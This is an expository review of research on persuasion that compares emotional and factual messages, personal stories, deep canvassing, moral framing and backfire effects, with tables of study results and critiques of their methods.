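An average effect near zero could hide opposite reactions, with some readers preferring emotional arguments and others factual ones. Lukin, Anand and colleagues looked for such differences in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), using people who had taken a short personality test. Participants gave their opinion on topics such as abortion, gun control and the death penalty, read a text, then gave their opinion again. The text was a factual reply from an online forum, an emotional reply from a forum, or a balanced summary of both sides from the website ProCon.org. The table shows the average change for people who started with an extreme opinion and for everyone else.

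| Text | Extreme initial opinion | Less extreme initial opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Factual reply | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Emotional reply | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The balanced summaries changed opinions more than either kind of reply, and the factual and emotional replies did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence that nuance persuades more than short, heated messages. The summaries were longer than the replies and professionally written, so balance may not explain their advantage. The study also had no group that answered twice without reading anything. Because a balanced summary doesn't push readers in one direction, the figures probably include movement either way, whereas someone arguing for a position wants movement toward it. The scale is also unclear, because the paper describes a slider from −5 to 5 but defines extreme opinions on a scale from 1 to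 5.

The results on personality are harder to interpret. Lukin and colleagues trained a computer program to predict whether a person's opinion would shift strongly in one direction, strongly in the other, or not much at all, and tested whether adding the person's personality scores improved its predictions. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the program's predictions that were right with the share of actual cases it found. Adding all five personality traits raised F1 from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional replies, from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual replies, and from 0.51 to 0.52 for balanced summaries.

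Personality therefore seems to matter most for emotional arguments. Openness to new experiences, conscientiousness and agreeableness each improved the predictions for emotional replies, while only agreeableness did so for factual ones. Lukin and colleagues conclude that open, conscientious and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments. But better predictions show only that a trait is related to how people respond. The predictions could have improved just as much if conscientious people were less easily moved. To find the direction of the effect, researchers would have to compare how far people with high and low scores on each trait moved towards the position argued.

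In more recent experiments, Andrews and colleagues found that readers' reactions to displayed emotion did not depend on their gender, age or tendency to take other people's perspectives. Familiarity with TikTok did not make people more forgiving of displayed emotion either. Regular users trusted Merrill more than other participants did when her post showed no face or a neutral one, but not when she looked sad.

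## Personal stories compared with facts

Patricia Merrill's tears showed readers how she felt about climate change, but she didn't tell a story, because she described nothing that had happened to her. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) treats a story as a series of events that follow one another in time, cause one another and involve characters who can think and feel. "Our street is poisonous" is emotive but isn't a story. "They moved the lorries onto our street in October, my son was wheezing by Christmas, and now he takes an inhaler to school" is a story, although none of its words is especially emotional.

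Although a true story is also a fact, researchers who compare the two use "facts" to mean statistics or findings that someone has read about, and "stories" or "anecdotes" to mean single cases.

### How a story could persuade

The usual explanation is narrative transportation, in which people become so immersed in a story that its events seem to unfold around them. *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions* (Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory. Readers first become absorbed and want to know what happens next. They then identify with a character, so someone who opposes the congestion charge may spend a few minutes wanting the lorries gone. Absorbed readers also think of fewer objections than they would when reading an argument.

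Kalla and Broockman give two reasons why stories meet fewer objections than arguments. An argument makes an explicit claim, such as that immigrants are only a small share of the population, and a listener can answer that they will still compete for jobs. A story about one immigrant's life has no such obvious rebuttal. People also tend to see an argument as an attempt to persuade them and a story as entertainment, so they feel less pushed by a story and resist it less.

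Some evidence suggests that anecdotes reduce scrutiny. According to *Narrative visualizations*, a paper on communicating risk, Rodriguez and colleagues found that people were less likely to notice flawed conclusions in media reports of scientific studies when the reports included anecdotes. But the anecdotes may have distracted people without immersing them.

Transportation is hard to place in Petty and Cacioppo's theory because an absorbed reader pays close attention to the story but not to the quality of an argument. If stories work as peripheral cues, their effects should fade quickly. But memory might make those effects last longer. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that anecdotes come to mind more easily than statistics.

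The theory implies that long stories should persuade more than short ones. A two-sentence anecdote should gain little from transportation, because a reader has little time to become absorbed in it or to care about the person in it. It might still persuade because it is memorable, frightening or hard to doubt. Falk and Lapesa, whose work Nabhani and colleagues review, found that raters judged longer stories and first-person stories more persuasive. There were only four raters, and they judged how persuasive the stories seemed, not whether anyone changed their mind.

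### When anecdotes persuade more than statistics

Earlier research is divided on whether narratives or statistics are more persuasive. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, a study of how each affects impressions of the speaker, cites two reviews that favoured narratives, and an experiment and a meta-analysis that favoured statistics.

Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, tried to explain the disagreement with a meta-analysis of 61 papers. They found that whether anecdotes or statistics persuade more depends on how emotionally engaged people are with the issue. Anecdotes persuaded more when the issue involved a severe threat, concerned health or affected the person directly, while statistics persuaded more when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health or the consequences fell on other people. Booth (2020), in *UTA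 study*, a press release from the University of Texas at Arlington, describes the situations that favor anecdotes as ones in which people feel anxious and vulnerable.

By this account, the story about the boy with the inhaler should work well on parents who live beside the same road, while figures for hospital admissions before and after the lorries arrived might work better on people across town. Many political subjects, such as tariffs or railway funding, seem closer to the conditions that favour statistics. However, the health papers surely differed from the rest in other ways too, such as the quality of the stories, so emotional engagement may not explain the whole pattern.

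Abortion is a political subject that meets the conditions favoring anecdotes. *The Personal is Political* (2025) reports that personal accounts of abortion reached a broader audience and persuaded people more than other appeals did. The researchers randomly assigned messages and also took account of which ones people would choose to read, so their finding covers both persuasion and reach.

However, people often become inured to anecdotes after hearing several, according to research by Slovic and colleagues cited in *Narrative visualizations*.

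### Respect for an opponent who tells a story

*Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) reports studies of what makes people respect someone they disagree with. In the first study, 56% of 251 participants said they would respect an opposing moral opinion based on facts, and 21% said the same of one based on personal experience. A representative sample of 859 Americans also expected to have more respect for an opponent who offered facts than for one who offered personal experiences.

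When participants read about a particular opponent, the result reversed. In a typical study, participants gave their view on gun policy and then read about a person who held the opposite view because of either a personal experience or something they had learned. Participants rated how rational the person seemed and how much they respected the person's view. The table shows average respect in six of these studies.

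| Opponent or text | Participants in the study | Personal experience | Facts | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents on tax, coal and guns | 177 | 4.90 | 4.46 | 0.38 |
| Opponent on guns, with an experience of harm | 255 | 5.34 | 3.95 | 0.96 |
| Opponent on guns, with real stories and statistics | 1,565 | 4.71 | 4.28 | 0.30 |
| *New York Times* op-eds on guns | 425 | 5.43 | 4.61 | 0.54 |
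| A Black woman's view on guns | 1,897 | 5.40 | 5.05 | 0.29 |
| A member of the public on immigration | 1,412 | 4.64 | 4.04 | 0.41 |

Of the six studies, the two largest found the smallest differences, about 0.3 standard deviations. In the study of the Black woman, Kubin and colleagues removed a possible bias from their earlier texts, where opponents awkwardly named the report where they had read each fact. They also added a version in which she gave no reason for her view. Respect for her averaged 4.70 in that version, so facts did raise respect, but only about half as much as experience did. They also report a pooled effect of 1.86 standard deviations for respect, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Another estimate from the same analysis, 0.58, is more believable.

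Personal experience earned an opponent more respect than facts only when it was relevant to the issue. In a disagreement about gun policy, an opponent whose business had gone bankrupt earned no more respect than one who cited facts, so pity alone doesn't explain the effect. Experiences of harm earned more respect than harmless ones, such as taking a firearm safety course, and opponents who had suffered themselves earned more than those whose friend had suffered.

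Transportation doesn't explain these results well, because many of the "stories" were single sentences, such as one about a young daughter hit by a stray bullet. Kubin and colleagues propose that people can always answer one statistic with another but find it hard to dispute someone's personal experience. In a study that varied both the subject and whether the other person agreed, participants doubted facts most when an opponent used them on a moral question. When people agreed, or disagreed about a nonmoral subject such as blenders, facts earned as much respect as experience.

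On immigration, participants even considered the experience of a member of the public truer than a scientist's own research. But they rated the two as equally rational and respected the scientist only slightly less (4.46 compared with 4.64).

These findings don't show that the stories changed anyone's view of guns or immigration. Someone can respect a mother whose daughter was hit by a bullet and still oppose the law she wants. Kubin and colleagues chose not to focus on persuasion, partly because they consider moral convictions extremely hard to change. Respect may be a first step toward persuasion, since people were also more willing to talk to opponents who shared experiences. However, in 137 interviews on CNN and Fox News with guests from the other political side, sharing experiences was not significantly related to respect overall, although hosts treated guests who did so as more rational.

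### Deep canvassing

Political scientists have sent canvassers door to door to test whether stories change opinions. Ordinary canvassers deliver arguments for a candidate or a policy, while deep canvassers spend most of the conversation exchanging stories and listening. Researchers have since included the deep canvassing method in the instructions for AI persuaders.

In Kalla and Broockman's experiment about unauthorised immigrants, the canvasser arrived unannounced, asked the voter's opinion of a policy and asked what considerations the voter saw on each side. The canvasser then told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were an immigrant, and asked the voter to recall receiving compassion at a time of real need. If the voter said something hostile about immigrants, the canvasser did not criticise it. The canvasser asked questions that encouraged the voter to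 say aloud what the stories implied for immigrants, and only afterwards corrected misconceptions and argued for the policy. At the end, the voter said whether the conversation had changed their mind.

The method is supposed to make changing one's mind less embarrassing. People who give in to an argument have to admit they were wrong, and they have even more reason to resist if the speaker has just condemned them. Voters who work out the conclusion from their own experience can treat it as their own idea.

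In 2018, Kalla and Broockman randomly assigned 7,870 registered voters in Tennessee and California to one of three conversations. The full version included an exchange of stories, and a shorter version left this out but kept the corrections and arguments. The third was a one-minute placebo conversation about another subject. Canvassers reached 2,374 of the voters. The researchers then measured opinions through online surveys that the voters had no reason to connect with the visit, so politeness to the canvasser is unlikely to explain the results.

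The table shows effects in standard deviations, compared with the placebo and averaged over all the follow-up surveys. It includes Broockman and Kalla's first experiment, published in 2016, and two later ones. Some people closed the door or hung up before discussing the policy, so the last column gives the estimated effect on those who began to discuss it.

| Conversation | Subject | Everyone reached | People who began the discussion |
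|---|---|---|---|
| 2016: stories in person and on video | Transgender people | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Stories and arguments | Unauthorised immigrants | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Arguments alone | Unauthorised immigrants | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Stories in person and on video | Transgender people | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Stories on video only | Transgender people | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Stories by phone | Transgender people | 0.04 | 0.08 |

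Arguments alone had an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and the difference between their effect and that of the full conversation was statistically significant. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the full conversation about immigrants moved the people reached by about 1.6 points on average on a 0–100 scale. The effect on policy opinions was small but lasting, at 0.11 standard deviations after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 in the final survey, which took place an average of four and a half months after the visit.

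Some of the change may have come from existing supporters becoming more certain. The average share of the pro-immigrant policies that voters *strongly* supported rose from 29% to 33%. The share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant.

Deep canvassing is emotive but also long. Voters who identified themselves at the door talked for an average of 11 minutes in the full version and 5 minutes in the version without stories. The extra time itself could have helped. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations were no more effective in their second experiment, and that filling the six-minute gap with more arguments would have created another difference between the groups. The second point is fair, but nobody has compared 11 minutes of stories with 11 minutes of arguments.

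A canvasser who leaves out the stories also has much less to listen to, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hearing a story from the effect of talking to a stranger who takes an interest and doesn't judge. The video-only version is closest to what a writer can do, because voters heard other people's stories without telling their own. It worked as well as the version in which they did both, but voters still had an attentive canvasser in front of them, which an essay can't provide.

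Arguments can also work without stories. The op-eds that Coppock and colleagues tested had a larger effect on the general public than any conversation in the table, even after 10 days. The readers had agreed to take part in a paid study and were thinking about subjects such as railway fees, whereas the canvassers interrupted people at home during an election campaign in which immigration was a leading issue. A good argument may be enough to persuade people who have no particular opinion about Amtrak.

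Deep canvassing also reaches few people. The canvassers in the 2018 experiment found only 30% of the voters assigned to them. At 11 minutes a conversation, each canvasser could have held at most five an hour, even without walking between doors.

### Ordinary people writing to their opponents

Martin Naunov, Carlos Rueda-Cañón and Timothy Ryan tested written messages in a study described in Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* (2025). More than 400 Americans, given an incentive to do well, wrote arguments to persuade someone who disagreed with them about immigration, climate or transgender rights. More than 3,000 others rated their opinions from 0 to 10, read a randomly chosen argument against their view, and rated their opinions again. A control group of 500 rated their opinions twice without reading an argument.

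About 30% of the attempts succeeded, while in about 11% the reader moved further away. The researchers could not distinguish that 11% from measurement error, the small changes people make when they answer the same question twice. Such changes can also go in the direction of the argument. If another 11% of readers would have moved that way by chance, the arguments themselves persuaded about 19%. The true figure could be lower, because readers who start at either end of the scale, 0 or 10, can only move toward the other side.

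According to Northwestern University, the most successful writers could see the issue from the other person's point of view, told personal stories and pointed out common ground. Writers who emphasised their political knowledge did worst, and bombarding readers with facts to prove them wrong didn't work either. Naunov thinks people become less defensive when writers tell stories and respectfully acknowledge the reader's view. Xu and Petty found something similar for two-sided messages.

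The experiment assigned arguments to readers at random, so it is good evidence that some people's messages persuade opponents more than others'. It is weaker evidence about why, because the writers chose whether to tell a story, and those who did may also have been more tactful or better at writing. Adding a story might not make a condescending writer more persuasive.

### Stories in ChangeMyView replies

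The same problem arises with replies on ChangeMyView. Two analyses of nearly the same million comments, posted between 2013 and 2015, reached different conclusions about stories.

For the 2025 analysis, Nabhani and colleagues identified stories using StorySeeker, a program that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts labelled by two experts. It detects sequences of events involving one or more people. The program found stories in 5.06% of the comments that earned a delta and 4.63% of the rest. About 1.11% of comments with a story earned a delta, compared with 1.01% of those without. In discussions where someone earned a delta, the successful users told slightly fewer stories than the other participants. Stories also did not work better for any particular aim, such as changing a belief or behaviour.

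Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, measured how story-like comments were instead of just sorting them into stories and non-stories. Seven students read 620 posts and comments, judged whether each contained a story, and rated narrative features, such as suspense, from 1 to 5. The researchers trained new programs on these judgments and used them to score 963,253 comments. A comment one standard deviation more story-like than another had 57% higher odds of earning a delta, after adjusting for length and for differences between the people involved. When the researchers sorted comments into two groups, those containing a story had 86% higher odds. In the earlier data, the unadjusted difference was only about 10%.

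Nabhani and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the finer scale, but the scale can't explain why the result for two groups is also so much larger. The new program may classify different comments as stories. Adjusting for authors may also matter. In the 2025 analysis, users who never earned a delta told more stories on average than other users, which would hide any benefit of stories unless researchers compare comments by similarly skilled people.

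The table shows how each feature was related to success when the other features stayed the same. Each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation.

| Feature | What the students looked for | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Missing details about past events that leave the reader intrigued | 1.82 |
| Suspense | Hints of what is to come, with the outcome delayed | 1.16 |
| Sequence | Events in a clear order | 1.06 |
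| Agency | Clearly defined characters who drive the action | 1.03 |
| Surprise | Unexpected information that changes the reader's understanding | 0.89 |

Curiosity and suspense fit the theory of transportation, since both keep a reader absorbed. The small figure for agency fits it less well, because identification requires a character. The result for surprise depends on the method. When the researchers recorded only whether surprise was present, it was associated with 51% *higher* odds. They suggest that some surprise helps but more disrupts the story. However, the features probably overlap so much that their separate figures are unreliable.

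The programs also learned these features from discussions chosen for having many stories, then scored nearly a million comments that mostly had none. A high score for "curiosity" may therefore sometimes reflect only specific details about the past. Even if the figure is right, deltas are so rare that 82% higher odds would raise a typical comment's chance of earning one from about 1% to 1.8%.

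## Moral conviction and resistance to argument

Kubin and colleagues studied respect for opponents instead of persuasion partly because they consider moral convictions extremely hard to change. If they are right, neither a short, heated message about abortion or gun control nor a long, careful one is likely to persuade people who disagree with it. Psychologists have tested how strongly such attitudes resist argument and whether some kinds of argument work better than others.

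### How researchers measure moral conviction

Moral conviction is the degree to which a person sees an attitude as a matter of right and wrong. Researchers measure it with surveys. According to *Moral and religious convictions*, people in a typical survey rate how far their attitude is "a reflection of your core moral beliefs and convictions" or "connected to your beliefs about fundamental right and wrong" on a 5-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

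Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* that researchers have to ask people whether they see an issue as moral, because it can be moral for one person and not for another. One opponent of a congestion charge may think it wrong to make poor people pay to use public streets, while another just doesn't want to pay. Both may oppose the charge equally strongly, but only the first has a moral conviction about it. In pooled results for 21 issues, people with stronger moral conviction were more likely to regard their position as objectively true (*r* = 0.50) and as valid everywhere (*r* = 0.44).

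People who regard their opinion as a fact have little reason to defer to anyone else. When the US Supreme Court let states decide whether to allow physician-assisted suicide, opponents with strong moral convictions considered the decision unfair and not binding, regardless of how legitimate they had thought the court was beforehand. Changing such an opinion may also threaten a person's sense of self. In three studies reported in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (Novak and Skitka, 2025), people with stronger moral conviction about an issue were more likely to say that their attitude expressed who they were as individuals. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a recent review, suggests that people also avoid information that challenges their moral beliefs, so they may not read an opposing argument at all.

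Novak and Skitka describe an experiment in which students gave their opinion on torturing suspected terrorists and, at least a day later, joined an online discussion where everyone else appeared to disagree with them. Students with stronger moral convictions gave in less, even when the researchers accounted for other measures of attitude strength. But this is evidence of resistance to a majority, which is different from resistance to good reasons. The evidence on majorities is also mixed, since *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes an experiment in which people did conform on moral dilemmas, though they may have had no settled opinion about them.

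Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite two earlier papers in which persuasive messages had less effect on attitudes that people had moralised more. This could mean that the messages changed those attitudes slightly or not at all, and writers need to know which.

### Motivated reasoning and backfire

Psychologists often explain this resistance by motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they want. They look hard for flaws in unwelcome evidence and accept welcome evidence without much checking. If so, long, careful arguments might fail to persuade opponents because they give them more to object to.

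Resistance to argument does not by itself prove that people's reasoning is biased. The doctoral thesis *The Intersection of Moral Psychology & Belief Formation* concludes that researchers can reasonably call a belief biased only if it departs from a well-specified standard of how people should reason. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability after new evidence, is one such standard. Suppose three people read evidence that is half as likely to exist if a claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, someone who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 33% likely. Someone who started at 90% should fall to 82%, and someone who started at 99% only to 98%. The third person has barely moved but has reasoned as well as the first. Whether a moral opinion can have a probability in this sense is disputed, but small shifts among confident people are not enough to show bias.

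In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which a correction made some people more confident in a false belief. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. If this effect were common, arguing with committed opponents would be worse than saying nothing.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues, where backfire seemed most likely, but found none. An earlier version of the research, which Poynter (2016) described, had found backfire on one of 36 topics, again the Iraqi weapons, but it disappeared when the researchers worded the correction more simply.

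Opposing groups also moved in the same direction. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly shifted liberals towards the facts on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. Conservatives showed no significant movement on about nine of the 52 issues, though they may have moved by too little for the experiments to detect.

But these experiments tested factual beliefs, and a person can accept a fact without changing a moral opinion that seemed to depend on it. Someone who learns that a congestion charge has cut traffic elsewhere may believe the figure and still think the charge unfair to the poor. There is less evidence on opinions, but it is similar. The libertarian op-eds that Coppock and colleagues tested moved both Republicans and Democrats towards the author's position. In the experiment by Naunov and colleagues, about 11%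 of readers moved away from the argument, no more than measurement error could explain.

Argument usually seems to move opponents a little in the intended direction. A writer who expects to convert them may see this as failure, because a reader who moves from 10 to 14 on a 100-point scale is still firmly opposed.

### Moral arguments and practical ones

A writer can argue that a policy is immoral or that it is impractical. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (Luttrell et al., 2019) compared the two kinds of argument on people who disagreed with the message. In one study, supporters of recycling read an essay against it that was about 430 words long. The moral version called recycling harmful and immoral, and claimed that its fumes kill pets and other animals. The practical version called it costly and unfeasible, partly because it puts more trucks on the road.

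The moral essay was more persuasive to people who had based their support for recycling on moral concerns, and the practical essay was more persuasive to other people. By this account, someone who thinks a congestion charge is unjust to the poor won't be persuaded much by the promise of faster buses. A better reply might be that exhaust fumes do most harm to poor families living beside busy roads. But the result only compares two essays, so it doesn't show that moralised attitudes are easy to change with the right one.

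Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, studied what else moral arguments do to the people they persuade. Across three experiments, 4,756 Americans read a neutral description of a new technology, either alone or followed by moral or practical arguments against it. The technologies were crime surveillance and algorithms that help employers choose whom to hire. The moral arguments warned of harm, discrimination or lost liberty, while the practical arguments warned of cost and inefficiency. The table shows effects in standard deviations, compared with the neutral description alone.

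| Study and arguments | Increase in opposition | Change in moral conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 1: surveillance, moral (harm) | 0.44 | +0.24 |
| 1: surveillance, moral (liberty) | 0.42 | +0.16 |
| 1: surveillance, practical | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| 2: hiring, moral | 0.44 | +0.22 |
| 2: hiring, practical | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3: hiring, moral | 0.78 | +0.55 |
| 3: hiring, practical | 0.67 | −0.20 |

Moral and practical arguments persuaded people about equally but had opposite effects on moral conviction, although the 0.10 fall in conviction in Study 1 was not quite statistically significant. In the two studies that measured emotions, the moral arguments also aroused more anger and disgust than the neutral description, while the practical ones did not. The extra anger and disgust therefore added little or no persuasion.

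Study 3 also tested willingness to compromise. In a game with real payments, participants negotiated with someone they believed held the opposite view of the hiring algorithm. Each could choose among six policies on how far to use it, and they got a deal only if both chose the same one. People who had read the moral arguments conceded less than those who had read the neutral description (*d* = −0.16). They were also more willing to vote for a candidate who shared their position and refused to negotiate. The practical arguments made no significant difference to concessions (*d* = −0.06), but the gap between −0.06 and −0.16 is small. The evidence that moral arguments reduce willingness to compromise more than practical arguments do is therefore weaker than the evidence that moral arguments raise moral conviction.

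This may suit a campaigner who wants supporters who will not give way, but it hinders a writer who is trying to settle a dispute. Most participants probably had no firm opinion about hiring algorithms before the study, so the results may not apply to abortion, where many people on both sides already have strong moral convictions.

A hostile opponent can have a similar effect without making any argument. D'Amore, van Zomeren and Koudenburg (2021), in *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts*, studied Dutch supporters of Zwarte Piet, a blackface character in a children's festival. Participants read an invented news report in which activists who wanted to change the character planned either a tolerant public debate or a campaign of intimidation and, if necessary, violence. Reading about intimidation made supporters angrier and more disgusted, and made them hold their position more as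 a moral conviction. These experiments show that hostility can entrench opponents, but an insulting essay is much milder than a threat of violence, so they don't show that a heated tone usually has this effect.

### Absolute moral language

People often express moral convictions in absolute terms, such as "always wrong". In *The Interplay Between Absolute Language and Moral Reasoning*, Blankenship, Craig and Machacek (2021) tested how this wording affects agreement by rewriting the statements in a standard morality questionnaire in two ways. In one version of a statement about inheritance, it was "always" wrong that children of wealthy parents inherit large sums while children of poor parents get nothing. In the other, there were "times" when the participant thought this was wrong. The researchers also measured how strongly each participant believed that moral rules hold whatever the consequences.

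Among people who put less weight on fixed rules, absolute wording reduced average agreement in both studies. On a 6-point scale, agreement fell from 4.0 to 3.67 in the first study (153 participants) and from 5.07 to 4.4 in the second (400 students), equivalent to drops of about 7 and 13 points on a 0–100 scale. Among people who put more weight on fixed rules, the wording had no significant effect on overall agreement in either study.

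However, the two versions make different claims. A person who thinks inherited wealth is sometimes unfair should agree with the milder statement and reject the absolute one, whatever they think of the style. The participants also answered a questionnaire instead of reading an argument, so their opinions may not have changed. The results still support the modest advice to write "always" only when the argument needs it, because the word gives readers who can think of an exception a reason to disagree. A hedge such as "sometimes" limits the claim to what they might accept.

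### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds. It draws on Moral Foundations Theory, which distinguishes five kinds of moral concern. Care and fairness are called individualising because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity are called binding because they hold groups together. In surveys, liberals mainly endorse the individualising concerns, and conservatives endorse all five.

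The standard example is Feinberg and Willer's *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (2013). Environmental campaigns usually appeal to care by asking people to protect nature from harm. Feinberg and Willer wrote a message that appealed to purity instead, calling pollution of the places where people live "disgusting". Conservatives who read it supported environmental laws more, and believed more in global warming, than those who read a message about harm that promoted the same policy.

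Later tests gave only partial support. In a preregistered study, *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) wrote separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity and tested them on 705 American adults. None of the three narrowed the gap between conservatives and liberals more than an ordinary environmental message did. The study was not an exact replication of the 2013 experiment, because it compared these messages with one that made no particular moral appeal and measured intentions to conserve rather than attitudes. Kim and colleagues also mention a Turkish study that did reproduce the effect of the purity message. Researchers have since asked AI persuaders to use moral reframing too.

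Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, ran a broader test with nine issues, including pornography, universal healthcare, military spending and same-sex marriage. Participants rated their agreement with a position on each issue from −100 to 100. About a week later they rated the same positions again, but two of the three groups first read a few sentences in favour of each one. One group read individualising arguments, such as the claim that banning same-sex marriage is discrimination. The other read binding arguments, such as the claim that marriage makes society more stable. The table shows the average change in participants' ratings across all nine issues. The last column subtracts the control group's change and converts the result to a 0–100 scale.

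| Readers | Arguments read | Change between surveys (−100 to 100) | Shift compared with control (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | None | −3.5 | – |
| Conservatives | Individualising | +5.7 | 4.6 |
| Conservatives | Binding | +4.5 | 4.0 |
| Liberals | None | −3.3 | – |
| Liberals | Individualising | +5.6 | 4.5 |
| Liberals | Binding | −5.5 | −1.1 |

Arguments about harm and fairness moved both sides by about the same amount. Binding arguments moved only conservatives, and the small fall among liberals could easily be due to chance. This contradicts the simplest version of moral reframing, in which conservatives should respond only to binding arguments. A liberal writer may therefore gain little by arguing for healthcare to conservatives in terms of national strength. A conservative writer addressing liberals would do well to argue from harm or fairness.

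Jansson and Strimling's estimates are fairly imprecise. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 375 participants, or roughly 50 liberals and 50 conservatives in each group. The 4-point shift among conservatives who read binding arguments has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The difference between the two kinds of argument among conservatives has a similar margin, so one kind could still be noticeably more persuasive. Answers on any single issue were too variable to analyse, and on three of the nine issues the binding arguments did not show the expected pattern.

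The arguments also supported positions that many participants already held, such as that it is always wrong for a married person to be unfaithful, so some of the shift may be people agreeing more firmly. The study did not measure moral conviction or test whether the change lasted. Still, a few sentences moved average opinion on moral questions by 4 or 5 points, a shift similar in size to many effects of message style on less contentious subjects.

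### Philosophical arguments and behaviour

Philosophers have also tested whether a full argument can change what people do. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant.

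In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the control group. The receipts are stronger evidence than most persuasion experiments offer, because they don't rely on students to report their own behaviour. The researchers also used vouchers to measure food choices and detected no effect, but few students used the vouchers.

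The class was longer and more careful than most attempts at persuasion, but the experiment can't show that the reasoning persuaded the students. The optional video may have persuaded some by upsetting them, and others may have followed classmates or a teaching assistant they liked. The researchers say it remains unclear which part of the teaching mattered. They also did not compare the class with a short emotional appeal.

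Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) made that kind of comparison for donations in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*. Their rational appeal used Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child should also help children far away. They added that people care more about those nearby because of how humans evolved, and that this is no reason to think distant children matter less. Their emotional appeal showed a picture of a single child in need, a method that had worked well in earlier research.

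Both appeals increased donations, and their effects did not differ significantly. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, combining them was not significantly better than using either alone. One appeal may still be somewhat more effective than the other, but the result contradicts the popular suspicion that only feeling, and not abstract argument, makes people act.

Few people have a moral conviction against helping poor children, though, and many students had probably never thought much about where their lunch came from. In both experiments, the argument mostly had to overcome habit, self-interest or indifference. An essay on abortion has to overcome readers' belief that its conclusion is wrong, and neither experiment tested whether a philosophical argument can do that.

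## How consistent the effects of message style are

The experiment on donations compared one philosophical argument with one photograph, and another argument or another photograph might have done better. Most experiments on style have this problem.

O'Keefe and Hoeken, whose pooled result for two-sided messages was almost exactly zero, looked for dependable effects across persuasion research. They reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, which covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis examined one choice a persuader makes, such as whether to tell a story. They left out studies that compared a message with no message, because they wanted to know how much the choice between versions matters. For fear appeals, they therefore used a meta-analysis that compared more and less frightening messages instead of the one by Tannenbaum and colleagues.

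The typical difference was small, with a median of *r* = 0.10 across the 30 averages. That is about 4 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 20. Even this estimate may be too high, since studies that find little difference are less likely to be published. But both versions of a message could still be persuasive, since the difference between them would also be small if each moved readers by about 10 points.

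### The average effect and the next message

A writer can't tell from an average effect how well a style will work in their next text. A confidence interval gives the range in which the *average* effect plausibly lies, and it narrows as studies accumulate. A prediction interval gives the range in which the effect in a *new, similar case* probably lies. If the effect really varies between topics, audiences and texts, the prediction interval stays wide however many studies there are.

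Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, give this formula:

95% prediction interval = average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across cases, SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is a multiplier close to 2 that depends on the number of studies. A confidence interval is the average ± *t* × SE, which leaves out τ.

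Suppose 25 experiments each compare a heated and a calm version of an argument. The heated version shifts readers by 3 points more on average, with a standard error of 1 point, and τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across experiments, is 4 points. With 25 studies, *t* is 2.06, so the confidence interval for the average effect is 3 ± 2.06, or 0.9 to 5.1. The heated version therefore persuades more on average. The prediction interval for the true effect in a new, similar experiment is 3 ± 2.06 × √17, or −5.5 to 11.5.

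Siemens and colleagues also show how to estimate the share of new cases in which the effect would fall above or below a given threshold. In this example, the heated version would do worse than the calm one in about 24% of new cases. It would do better by at least 2 points in 59% of cases and worse by at least 2 points in 12%. Someone who had read only that heated messages are "significantly more persuasive" would not expect them to do worse this often.

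The table gives O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures for the choices closest to length, nuance and emotion. The last column applies the same calculation to these figures, assuming the true effects follow a bell curve.

| First option compared with second | Studies | Average *r* | 95% prediction interval | New cases where the first option does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided or one-sided | 107 | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 | 51% |
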